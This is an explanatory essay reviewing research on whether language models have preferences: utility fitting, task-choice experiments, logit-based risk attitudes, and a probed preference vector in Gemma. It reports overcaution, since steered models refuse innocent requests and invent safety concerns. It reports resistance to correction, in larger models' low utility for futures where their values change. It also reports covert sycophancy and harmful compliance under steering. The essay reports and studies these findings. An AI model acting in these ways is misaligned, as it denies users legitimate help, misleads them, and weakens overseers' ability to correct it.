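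When two tasks' Elo scores differ by 200 points, the language model has a 76 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scored task. The chance rises to 91 per cent for a gap of 400 points and 97 per cent for 600. This is the same noisy model of choice that AI researchers apply to people, except that the scores absorb β, the parameter for how consistently someone chooses the option they value more. A wide gap can therefore mean a strong preference or merely a consistent one.

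Suppose a language model chooses a question about fungi over one about a broken printer 76 per cent of the time, and the printer question over a request to recommend a phone 76 per cent of the time. On the Elo scale, each of these rates corresponds to a gap of 200 points. Fungi must then score 400 points above phones, and the model should choose fungi over phones 91 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures. Ten options form 45 pairs but have only nine gaps between adjacent scores, so many patterns of choice fit no set of scores.

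Neither scores nor a utility function can fit choices that form a cycle. If the model always picks fungi over the printer, the printer over the phone, and the phone over fungi, the method's best fit gives all three options the same score. It then predicts 50 per cent for every pair, even though the model makes the same choice every time it sees a given pair.

The method returns scores even if the model chooses at random, so researchers need to test the scores on pairs they left out of the fit.

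### Stated choices about the world

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of events from a set of 500 short descriptions and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The events included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, an asteroid strike, and spending three hours translating legal documents. The answers had no consequences, so these are stated preferences.

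The researchers used a Thurstonian model instead of Bradley–Terry. It gives each outcome a variance as well as an average utility, to allow for outcomes that a language model judges erratically. They tested 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, asking about each pair twenty times, ten in each order. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the choice in 92.0 per cent of pairs not used in the fit, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that answered at random.

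More capable models were more consistent. The accuracy of the fitted utilities had a correlation of about 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the utilities with lotteries and open-ended questions. For more capable models, the fitted utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes. The open-ended questions included which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The utilities therefore helped predict answers to a different kind of question, though those answers were still only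 statements about a hypothetical choice.

The researchers conclude from these results that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", and that AIs are acquiring their own goals. The accuracy on held-out pairs is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers follow a ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking belongs to GPT-4o rather than to a character it is playing. The researchers also had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, answer as various American politicians. The utilities from its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. Random answers couldn't produce a correlation of 0.98, so a model can evidently produce an orderly ranking on behalf of somebody else.

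### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They say the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's if asked directly.

They didn't get the ten-to-one figure by offering that trade. They estimated the utility of various numbers of lives in each country, fitted a curve of the form

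U(N) = a ln N + b,

and worked out which numbers had equal utility. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. Suppose the difference in b is 0.46. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6 lives to one. With a slope of 0.2, it is ten to one. So a model that pays little attention to the number of lives in a question can produce a dramatic exchange rate from a small difference between countries.

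The bias is still real, since the model favours Japan when the numbers are equal. But "it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person" predicts a specific choice, and researchers can test it by offering the model that choice in a setting where it acts on its answer. A difference in fitted utilities supports the weaker claim that the model leans towards Japan in forced choices about deaths.

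The order of the options raises a similar problem. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option had that label. When the researchers raised the money to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice no longer depended on the label. They infer that always picking "A" is one way a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging the answers over both orders made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

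Averaging would also help if the model had a constant pull towards "A" and a weak preference for the car. Suppose, however, that the pull adds 4 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing "A", while the preference adds 1 when "A" labels the car and subtracts 1 when it labels the money. The log-odds are then 5 in one order and 3 in the other. The model will answer "A" at least 95 per cent of the time in both orders, so the average will make it look nearly indifferent. Its forced answers will be barely distinguishable from those of a model with no preference at all.

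### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues wanted to study choices that had consequences. They object that most studies ask models what they would prefer without making them face the consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, compared stated with "revealed" preferences. It asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then had them decide what to do in an imagined trolley scenario. Wang and colleagues point out that this second choice was also hypothetical.

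In their own experiments, a model names its choice on the first line of its reply and then has to do the task it chose. They tested twenty models from ten companies, ranging in ability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which makes it a fact about behaviour, and they take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status.

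In experiments, economists pay people according to their choices because people care about money and so have a reason to answer truthfully. Wang and colleagues say that their design follows the same logic, except that the model has to do the task it picks. But this gives the model a reason to choose truthfully only if it matters to the model which task it does. Offering the same pairs without requiring the work would show whether having to do the task changes the choice. The design does ensure that the model acts on its choice, so a model that picks the shorter list to sort also sorts that list.

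In the first experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one with exactly twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 150 choices for each task.

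A model might choose less work whatever the task, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks that required the model to produce a similar number of tokens. Models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of intelligence was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that don't. The second correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and both samples are small.

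Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but it might also be an aversion to making mistakes. All three tedious tasks have right answers, while the creative ones don't. The models were also told not to show their working, so every extra number to convert adds another chance of a mistake. Copying out a list is tedious but hard to get wrong, so one could separate the two explanations by asking models to choose between copying a short list and a long one. A model that avoids tedium should choose the short list, while one that avoids mistakes should have a much weaker preference.

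### "Leisure" questions and unwelcome truths

For the second experiment, the researchers chose 180 questions from the website Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, product recommendations and ethical judgments, and added twenty of their own, which they call "leisure" questions. To create these, they invited the models to write about anything they wanted, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a casually worded question that might have prompted each piece. An essay on fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special.

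Each model then made 900 choices between questions from different categories. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Concept explanations and troubleshooting came next, and all twenty models strongly avoided recommendations and ethical judgments. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points. The models ordered the categories similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.79.

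"Leisure" here refers to subject matter rather than to less work, since every model wrote more when it was free to choose its subject than when it answered Quora questions. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B label the 400 free essays, and it labelled 336 of them "contemplative". The most common themes were memory and attention. The free essays therefore help to predict which of two questions the models will pick, so they add information beyond a summary of those choices.

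Another possible explanation for the prediction is that models favour text that resembles their own, since a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. Researchers could test this by using the same procedure to turn ordinary answers about printers and phones into questions. If models chose those just as often, the source of the question would matter more than the chance to write about memory.

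For a more detailed analysis, Wang and colleagues had all twenty models label 514 questions for fifteen features. One feature, "uncomfortable truth", was how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. The table gives the effects of four features in Elo points, and the implied chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it. The last column shows how well the models agreed on the labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

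| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it | Agreement on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | −463 | 7% | 0.82 |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% | 0.57 |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% | 0.57 |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% | 0.42 |

The researchers call the aversion to unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". They suggest that training has made flattery less open, so that models now avoid a question when an honest answer would hurt. The forced choices alone don't establish this explanation. In ordinary use, a person asks one question and the model can't choose a different one. If the aversion is a form of sycophancy, models that show it strongly should also give softer or vaguer answers when the unwelcome question is the only one, which the forced choices don't test.

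The labels add to the uncertainty. Agreement between the models' labels was 0.57 across all fifteen features, and as low as 0.30 for whether a question was ambiguous. The main analysis used each model's own labels to explain that model's choices. Using the most popular label instead gave similar but far from identical effects, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two sets. The biggest differences were for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. The estimates for obscenity also rest on few examples, since 94 per cent of its labels were "none".

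Wang and colleagues think the disagreement strengthens their case, because a model avoids the questions that it labels uncomfortable, even if other models label them differently. That would be a sensible reply for a person whose judgement comes first and guides their choice. In a language model, the same trained tendency to avoid certain wording may produce both the label and the choice, in which case the label doesn't explain the choice.

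### Real estate, and the first option on the list

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from real occupations. Models made 720 choices between tasks from different sectors and then began the work. The researchers stopped them after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no advance information that this would happen. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate lowest. The models' orderings of the sectors were less similar in this experiment, with a median correlation of 0.53.

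For some models, the position of a task mattered more than its content. The researchers included a term for position when fitting the scores, so the published scores exclude its effect. For Llama 3.3 70B choosing between occupational tasks, this term was 964 points in favour of the first option, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by 257. Even if the second task scored 300 points higher than the first, the model would still choose the first about 98 per cent of the time.

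These biases also vary with the set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option by 284 points with the Quora questions and the first by 196 with the occupational tasks. Models that reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points on both sets, compared with 230 on the Quora questions and 417 on the occupational tasks for models that never do.

Wang and colleagues confirm with these new choices that more capable models produce fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between ability and the log probability of a cycle was −0.67. However, they did not correct for position bias when counting cycles. The order of each pair was random, so a model that always took the first option would in effect choose at random and produce cycles in a quarter of triples. When they left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for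 the Quora questions and was only −0.25 for the occupational tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero with thirteen models. They reply that a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. That is right when asking whether somebody could exploit the model, but it doesn't settle whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences over work.

The researchers also describe many of these preferences as emergent, because training objectives don't easily explain them. AI companies want models that will do tedious work, and nobody set out to make a model dislike real estate. But training can produce a preference that doesn't serve the training objective, as it did when the CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say at which stage of training a preference appeared, because they had no access to the models from before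 the later stages.

### Reading a preference from the logits

A forced choice shows only which option the model picked, so a model that leans slightly towards A may give the same answer as one that leans heavily. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid this problem by looking at the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before it draws one at random. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is its logit and τ, the temperature, sets how random the draw is.

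This has the same form as the noisy model of choice, with the logit in place of utility. Economists normally have to infer utilities from many choices, but the researchers could read the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" after running the model once. They did this for seven models with public weights. For five others, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the gap from repeated answers.

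The equivalence alone doesn't show whether a model has preferences. The proof uses only the rule for drawing tokens, so it holds for any set of logits, including those of a model that always prints "A". Like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, the equivalence assigns the highest utility to whatever the system is most likely to do. Logits don't reveal the mechanism either. At temperature 1, the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds of the two answers, which an observer could also estimate by asking the same question enough times.

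Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the logits from different prompts were consistent with one another. They offered the models pairs of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies), and required a one-letter answer. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models ranked it first. Cycles, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, were rare in most models, though Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in only 86 per cent of the triples that tested for them.

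The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. When the same investment was offered as both A and B, most models strongly favoured one letter, though an unbiased model would give each the same probability. The researchers also added a third investment that was worse than the other two, which shouldn't affect the odds between those two. On their index, where 1 means the odds stayed the same, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about fifteen.

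A model can score high on this index without having orderly preferences. A model that chose at random would get a perfect score, because its odds of choosing each option would never change. Llama 3.1 8B, which scored highest, also responded more weakly to returns and risks than any other model.

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers fitted the utility function

V = μ − βR,

where μ is the expected return and R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation. Here, β is the penalty for risk and has nothing to do with the β in the noisy model. All twelve models had a positive β, so all were averse to risk, but the estimates ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B.

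Suppose investment A returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and B returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. R is then 261 for A and 1,000 for B. For Qwen, V is about 5.2 for A and 6.9 for B, so it should prefer B. For Ministral, V is about 3.0 for A and −1.4 for B, so it should prefer A. Neither preference is strong. With the fitted scales, and ignoring position, Qwen would choose B about 63 per cent of the time and Ministral would choose A about 61 per cent of the time.

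The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β and checked whether their method recovered them from pairs of investments that the model hadn't seen in training. For a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and for 0.0045 it was 0.00456. They say both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their published standard errors from its estimate. The estimates are still close enough to show that the method can find a risk attitude if the model has one.

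A fitted β therefore predicts choices between new investments. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to portfolios and single-token answers. They leave open whether the same attitude persists when a model reasons at length before answering. Many models now reason this way by default, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments those models had different position biases from the rest.

### Do the preferences carry over?

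Researchers who study the cultural values of language models have met the same difficulty. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call the evaluation of cultural alignment unreliable. If changing the wording or order of a question can reverse a model's answer, survey results may reflect the format of the survey rather than the model's values.

Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed them after long passages of code. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. But these utilities average over both orders of each pair, so they can be stable even if the answer a person gets to a question asked in one order depends heavily on that order.

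Ranking outcomes is also a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's utilities from its choices and ask separately for its beliefs. This lets them tell whether a bad decision came from a factual error or an unwanted preference, the same distinction needed to explain Sam's mouthful of wasabi. They find that models fall short of maximising expected utility, and Wang and colleagues describe the coherence they found as only moderate. Yamin and colleagues still consider the method useful for evaluating models, but say that it describes observable behaviour and not the internal mechanisms that produce it.

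The most direct way to test whether a fitted utility affects a model's behaviour in other contexts is to offer high-utility outcomes as rewards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that had received high utility in the models' forced choices, in return for high-quality work. They found no reliable effect. They conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that the preferences have incentive value for the models or affect what they do in other contexts.

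A person who likes kayaks might also ignore the offer of a kayak, because they don't believe they will get it or are already working as well as they can. A language model has good reason to doubt that it will receive anything, and its training may already push it to do its best. So the result doesn't show that the models lack a preference in the sense of a disposition to choose, but it does count against the common assumption that whatever a model picks in a forced choice will also motivate it.

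Shen, Clark and Mitra provide similar evidence in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite. They found a substantial gap between the values that models state and the actions they choose. These results do not rule out a shared cause inside the model, and researchers have found an internal direction that predicts choices between tasks. But forced choices alone do not show whether the state that produces them affects anything else the model does.

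### What the ascriptions are for

A behavioural preference is enough to forecast what a model will do in conditions close to those of the test. A company that lets a model choose between investments can measure the model's attitude to risk without knowing what produces it. The company should use its own prompts, though, and include the effect of option order in its forecast instead of averaging over different orders. Wang and colleagues worry that models may steer conversations towards tasks they prefer, or work less hard on the others. A forced choice suggests which tasks to check, and the company then has to compare the quality of the work.

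Some safety questions are also about behaviour. If a worthless third option changes an AI agent's odds of choosing each of the other two, a seller could add one to a list to influence what the agent buys. Neither the seller nor the agent's owner needs a theory of how the agent works internally. Buchanan and Foster find that adding such an option mostly affects the strength of a preference and leaves the order unchanged, so this should work best when the choice is close.

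Fitted utilities are harder to use for predicting whether a model will resist its developers. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, and found that larger models gave lower utility to the more drastic reversals. They call this a decline in corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, but add that it doesn't indicate that today's models actively resist changes to their values. A model could rank such a future low and still do nothing to prevent it. To find out, researchers would have to give the model a chance to interfere.

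They also propose a remedy called utility control. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The researchers say that this aims at the underlying preferences instead of surface behaviour. But they used forced-choice questions for both the training and this test. On open-ended questions, the model named the option with the highest utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the training. Developers who want to change how a model acts as an agent would need evidence from agentic tasks.

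Claims about welfare need more than a disposition to choose. On some views, a being's life goes better when it gets what it prefers, and Wang and colleagues mention that AI systems' preferences may support such claims about their welfare. If any reliable disposition counted, the thermostat would be better off at its set temperature, and Llama 3.3 70B would be better off whenever it got the first task on the list. Most people who find these views attractive have in mind a being to whom it matters whether its preferences are satisfied. Some think this requires consciousness, and others think it requires an internal state that represents the outcome and guides what the being does. The experiments don't test for either, and Wang and colleagues chose their definition partly to avoid questions about consciousness.

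A model's choices between tasks could still be useful to somebody who had other grounds for thinking that its welfare matters. They would be a first guide to which tasks to give it, such as fewer lists to sort and more questions about memory. That person would have to specify whose preferences these were, since a model can answer as different personas, and exclude the effects of the options' position and wording.

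Wang and colleagues also mention trade, in which people would offer an AI system something it prefers in return for its cooperation. Trade doesn't require the system to be conscious, but the offer has to change what the system does. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this effect and found that the models didn't reliably work better for the outcomes they had said they preferred.

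## A direction inside a language model that tracks its choices

Researchers can also look inside a model for a state that produces its choices between tasks. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports good evidence of such a state in Google's Gemma-3-27B and weaker evidence in Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

The researchers found a direction in the models' activations. It consists of a linear probe's weights, one for each activation in a layer (5,376 in Gemma). The probe uses these weights to score each task, and steering along the direction raises or lowers that score. The researchers call the direction a preference vector because the score predicts how readily the model chooses the task.

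### Wanting a task and describing it

A probe can predict choices without detecting anything like a preference. If a model always chooses maths problems, any probe that detects maths will predict its choices, even though the probe identifies only the subject of the task. Gilg and colleagues were looking for an evaluative representation. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, defines this as an internal state that encodes how much the system wants something and helps drive its choices.

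They used three tests for an evaluative representation. First, it should predict choices among kinds of task that the probe was not trained on, where a probe that only detected maths would fail. Second, its score for a task should change when the model's preference changes, even if the task stays the same. Third, changing the score should change the model's choice.

To measure preferences, the researchers offered each model pairs of tasks, let it carry out the one it chose, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The tasks came from five public collections and included real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths and harmful requests. They then showed the model each task by itself, recorded its activations at the end of the user's message, and trained the probe to estimate the task's utility from them. Because each of these prompts contains only one task, the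 probe can't succeed by detecting which of two tasks the model is about to start.

### Unfamiliar tasks and topics

On tasks left out of the training, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. In the earlier write-up, a probe with a correlation of 0.86 correctly predicted the model's choice in 77 per cent of pairs. The utilities themselves predicted only about 87 per cent of the choices correctly.

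The researchers also trained the probe on thirteen of fourteen topics and tested it on the remaining one. If that topic was fiction, a probe that had learned only that maths scores high and harmful requests score low would have no basis for predicting the scores. In the earlier write-up, which used twelve topics, Gemma's correlation fell slightly, from 0.86 to 0.82.

A task's wording may still reveal a lot about how attractive it is, so the researchers trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their first encoder reached only 0.35 on unseen topics. After a commenter objected that it was far too small for a fair comparison, they replaced it with a stronger one, which came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on the version of Gemma that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. The paper uses the stronger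 encoder, and the preference vector still beats it in both models, by a wider margin on unseen topics than on familiar ones.

The result for the untrained assistant is puzzling because a model that has only learned to continue text has no settled preferences between tasks. The earlier write-up offers two explanations. The model may already represent what the character it is writing would value, or it may have complex descriptive features that happen to correlate with what assistants like. The second test is important because prediction can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

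### The same task under a different preference

In the simplest version of the second test, the prompt says that the model adores cheese or that it hates cheese, and researchers check how the probe's score changes for tasks about cheese. A harder version uses conflicting preferences, for example by giving a maths problem about cheese to a model that hates cheese but usually likes maths. Across such tasks, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with changes in how often Gemma chose the task. A probe that only detected whether the prompt mentioned cheese couldn't produce this correlation, because both prompts mention it.

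In the subtlest version, the researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. They compared the probe's scores for fifty tasks under the two biographies. The probe ranked the task matching that subject first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

The most dramatic version uses an "evil" persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys suffering and is disgusted by constructive work. With no persona prompt, harmless requests scored higher than harmful ones. Under the evil persona, harmful requests scored higher, but only in Gemma and only when the researchers read the score at the end of a reply they had written for the model. When they read it at the end of the user's request, the gap shrank towards zero without reversing. In Qwen, the gap shrank in both places. The text encoder didn't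 reproduce Gemma's reversal, although it separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's message.

The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, though it was trained on tasks. In Gemma, true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations above false ones by default and 1.84 below them when the model was playing a compulsive liar. In Qwen, the scores of statements from the two sides of American politics reversed order when the persona changed from a Democrat to a Republican. The direction may therefore represent something broader than a preference for tasks, such as whether the current persona would accept what it has read. Gilg and colleagues cite related work on another Qwen model, in which a single direction controlled judgements about value, sentiment and truth.

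### Moving the choice

For the third test, the researchers gave Gemma a pair of tasks, added the preference vector to the activations at the words of one task, and subtracted it at the words of the other. They did this at layer 23 of 62, with changes of up to 6 per cent of the activations' usual size. Across 150 pairs, this moved the chance that Gemma would choose a given task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent. Changing the activations for only one of the tasks moved the chance by about 50 percentage points in total. When both tasks were harmless, this mostly lowered the chance and was less effective at raising it.

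Steering gives much better evidence about causes than prediction does, because the researchers set the score themselves. In the earlier write-up, steering had an effect of only about 17 percentage points, and random directions had no effect on average. The team used the probe that predicted best, which came from layer 31. But steering works well only between layers 17 and 26, while prediction is best between layers 26 and 35.

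The figures of 1 and 99 per cent probably overstate the effect of steering a little, for two reasons, though neither could make a small effect look this large. The researchers chose layer 23 using 50 other pairs, but 38 of the 150 test pairs contained at least one task from those pairs. They had also planned to steer by up to 5 per cent and extended the range to 6 per cent after looking at the results for the 150 pairs, so they call the range exploratory.

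The more serious limit is that steering failed in Qwen. The probe predicted utilities better in Qwen than in Gemma, but pushing along its direction moved the choice by only about 6 percentage points at best, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much larger pushes didn't help. This was a small pilot with ten pairs and six layers. Qwen also sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and other researchers have found that steering along a single direction has weaker effects in models of this kind. But until somebody steers Qwen's choices, there is evidence only that the model contains information about preference.

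A direction that predicts a model's choices well can still steer them badly, even if the model uses the information the direction captures. Suppose one activation equals the appeal of a task plus the length of the prompt, and another equals the length alone. The best probe for appeal subtracts the second from the first. Pushing the activations along that direction raises the first and lowers the second, so the value for length that later layers receive also falls. To change only the appeal, researchers would need to push only the first activation.

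Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, also found, in three smaller models including a Gemma and a Qwen, that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference, which is the average activation for examples with the concept minus the average for examples without it. An obvious next experiment on the larger Qwen would be to steer with the average activation for well-liked tasks minus that for disliked ones.

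Nobody outside the team appears to have replicated the preference vector yet. The team repeated the fitting and probing on GPT-OSS-120B, where the correlation on unseen tasks was 0.915, but did not report steering that model. The closest independent work concerns emotions. Anthropic researchers had found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two small open models. The main axis of variation among the emotions matched how pleasant they were about as closely as it had in Claude. But in one of the models, the distinction between pleasant and unpleasant was strong in early layers and collapsed towards the later ones. Findings about where one model represents an evaluation may therefore not apply to others.

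### Compliance with the prompt

Prompts that assign a persona are instructions, so the vector might track how well a task fits the prompt. If so, harmful requests score higher under the evil persona because choosing them follows the prompt.

Gilg and colleagues' best reply to the objection that the vector only increases compliance with the prompt comes from steering the evil persona. If the objection were right, adding the vector should make the persona choose the harmful task, whichever task's words the researchers added it to. Instead, the persona chose whichever task they steered towards, including harmless tasks that its prompt told it to despise. Steering worked nearly as well when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message. The chance of choosing the steered task ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with 6 to 94 per cent when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

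They also point out that the probe's training used no persona prompt, though they acknowledge that a compliance signal could still correlate with the default assistant's preferences. Pushing hard in either direction also makes the model less cooperative. Gemma refuses innocent requests and invents safety concerns when the vector is subtracted, and says some work is beneath it when the vector is added. The researchers say all this counts against a simple compliance reading but doesn't rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out in the context.

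The second possibility, that steering makes one task stand out, resembles an objection to the earlier write-up. A commenter suggested that the probe might detect the likely topic of the next part of the text, and proposed testing it on a choice between two statements about Abraham Lincoln. The reply was that the probe is applied to one task at a time, when the model has not been given a choice. That answers the objection for probing but not for steering, because the researchers steer the model's activations when the prompt contains both tasks.

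In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers hid an ethical problem in a long business request, such as a finance chief's email tipping off a friend about a secret acquisition. Gemma normally pointed out the problem, but it stopped when the researchers added the vector at the words describing the tip-off. When they subtracted the vector at the matching words in an innocent version, Gemma reported nonexistent ethical problems 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they subtracted it elsewhere in the text. Gemma behaved as though adding the vector had made the passage more acceptable. If the vector had merely made the words stand out, Gemma should have been more likely to notice the tip-off.

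Forced choices don't show whether the state behind them affects anything else. In Gemma, changing the preference vector also affects warnings, refusals and the model's reports of its own willingness, which in one example went from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10. Adding the vector throughout a prompt raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. The state therefore does more than determine whether the model answers "A" or "B", and "preference for a task" is a rather narrow name for it.

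### What the personas have in common

The researchers gave Gemma six personas and compared them with the default assistant. The personas were an evil character named Damien Kross, a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. Their utilities differed a great deal. The mathematician preferred physics and number theory and avoided writing a romantic comedy scene, while one of the slacker's favourite tasks was to say whether sharks are mammals. The highest correlation between any two sets was 0.51, and the evil persona's utilities were negatively correlated with those of several others.

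The researchers tested whether the personas shared any internal machinery by training a probe on one persona and using it to predict the utilities of another. In all 42 combinations, the probe was more accurate than simply assuming that the second persona liked the same things as the first, so it detects something the personas share. Steering with the assistant's vector also controlled the choices of every persona.

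The personas only partly share this direction, however. Excluding the default assistant, a probe's predictions for a new persona had an average correlation of 0.43 with that persona's utilities and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. So a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker still tends to reflect the mathematician's tastes. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

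The results are also mixed when training, rather than a prompt, creates the persona. The team tested eleven characters that other researchers had trained into copies of Llama-3.1-8B. For all eleven, the probe from the ordinary model predicted preferences better than assuming they were unchanged. It also did better for a version trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice, though with a correlation of only 0.25. But when the team trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between it and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use shared representations for its personas, while a larger one can keep them separate.

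An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas". The latest version says some preference information transfers across the prompted personas the team tested, which fits these results better.

The personas seem to share part of the way Gemma represents how much the current character favours something. The transfer doesn't mean that they also share one underlying set of preferences. If every character a model plays were the default assistant with something added, as some people suspect, the errors in the probes' predictions should lean towards the assistant's tastes. They leaned about as much towards Aura's and the strategist's tastes as towards the assistant's, and slightly more towards the mathematician's. When the researchers added the vector during open conversation, the evil persona became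 more evil, while the default assistant's rating for evil stayed at the bottom of the scale.

### Whose preference is it?

The statement "Gemma prefers maths to romantic comedy" is therefore incomplete, because it's true of the mathematician but false of some other characters that the same weights can produce. An observer could attribute the preference to the weights, the character, or a particular conversation.

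In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that people who use an AI product are mainly dealing with a character, the Assistant. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it by or about people, and to do this well it has to model what those people believe and want. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an assistant. On this account, the further training mostly refines how the model represents the Assistant.

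*The persona selection model* formally describes this as updating a probability distribution. After the first stage of training, the model has many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example in which the Assistant gives a certain reply makes the hypotheses that predicted it more probable and the others less so. This explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write such code, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. If the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, the same reply is no longer evidence of malice, and the model doesn't begin to express a wish to harm people.

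Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to say that a language model wants something but reasonable to say that the Assistant does, just as we can discuss what a character in a novel wants. But a novelist can write about a character who loves tea without loving tea or making any, whereas when a model represents the Assistant as wanting to do a task, the model does the task, and changing the representation changes which task it does. The Assistant's preference therefore affects the system's behaviour in the way we would expect the system's own preference to.

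Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes, which people often picture as a monster called a shoggoth wearing a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism selects which character to play. If a company trains a model to keep users talking, the model might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest, even though none of the characters wants to prolong the conversation. An observer could correctly predict that the system will favour long conversations but could not find out why by studying only the characters.

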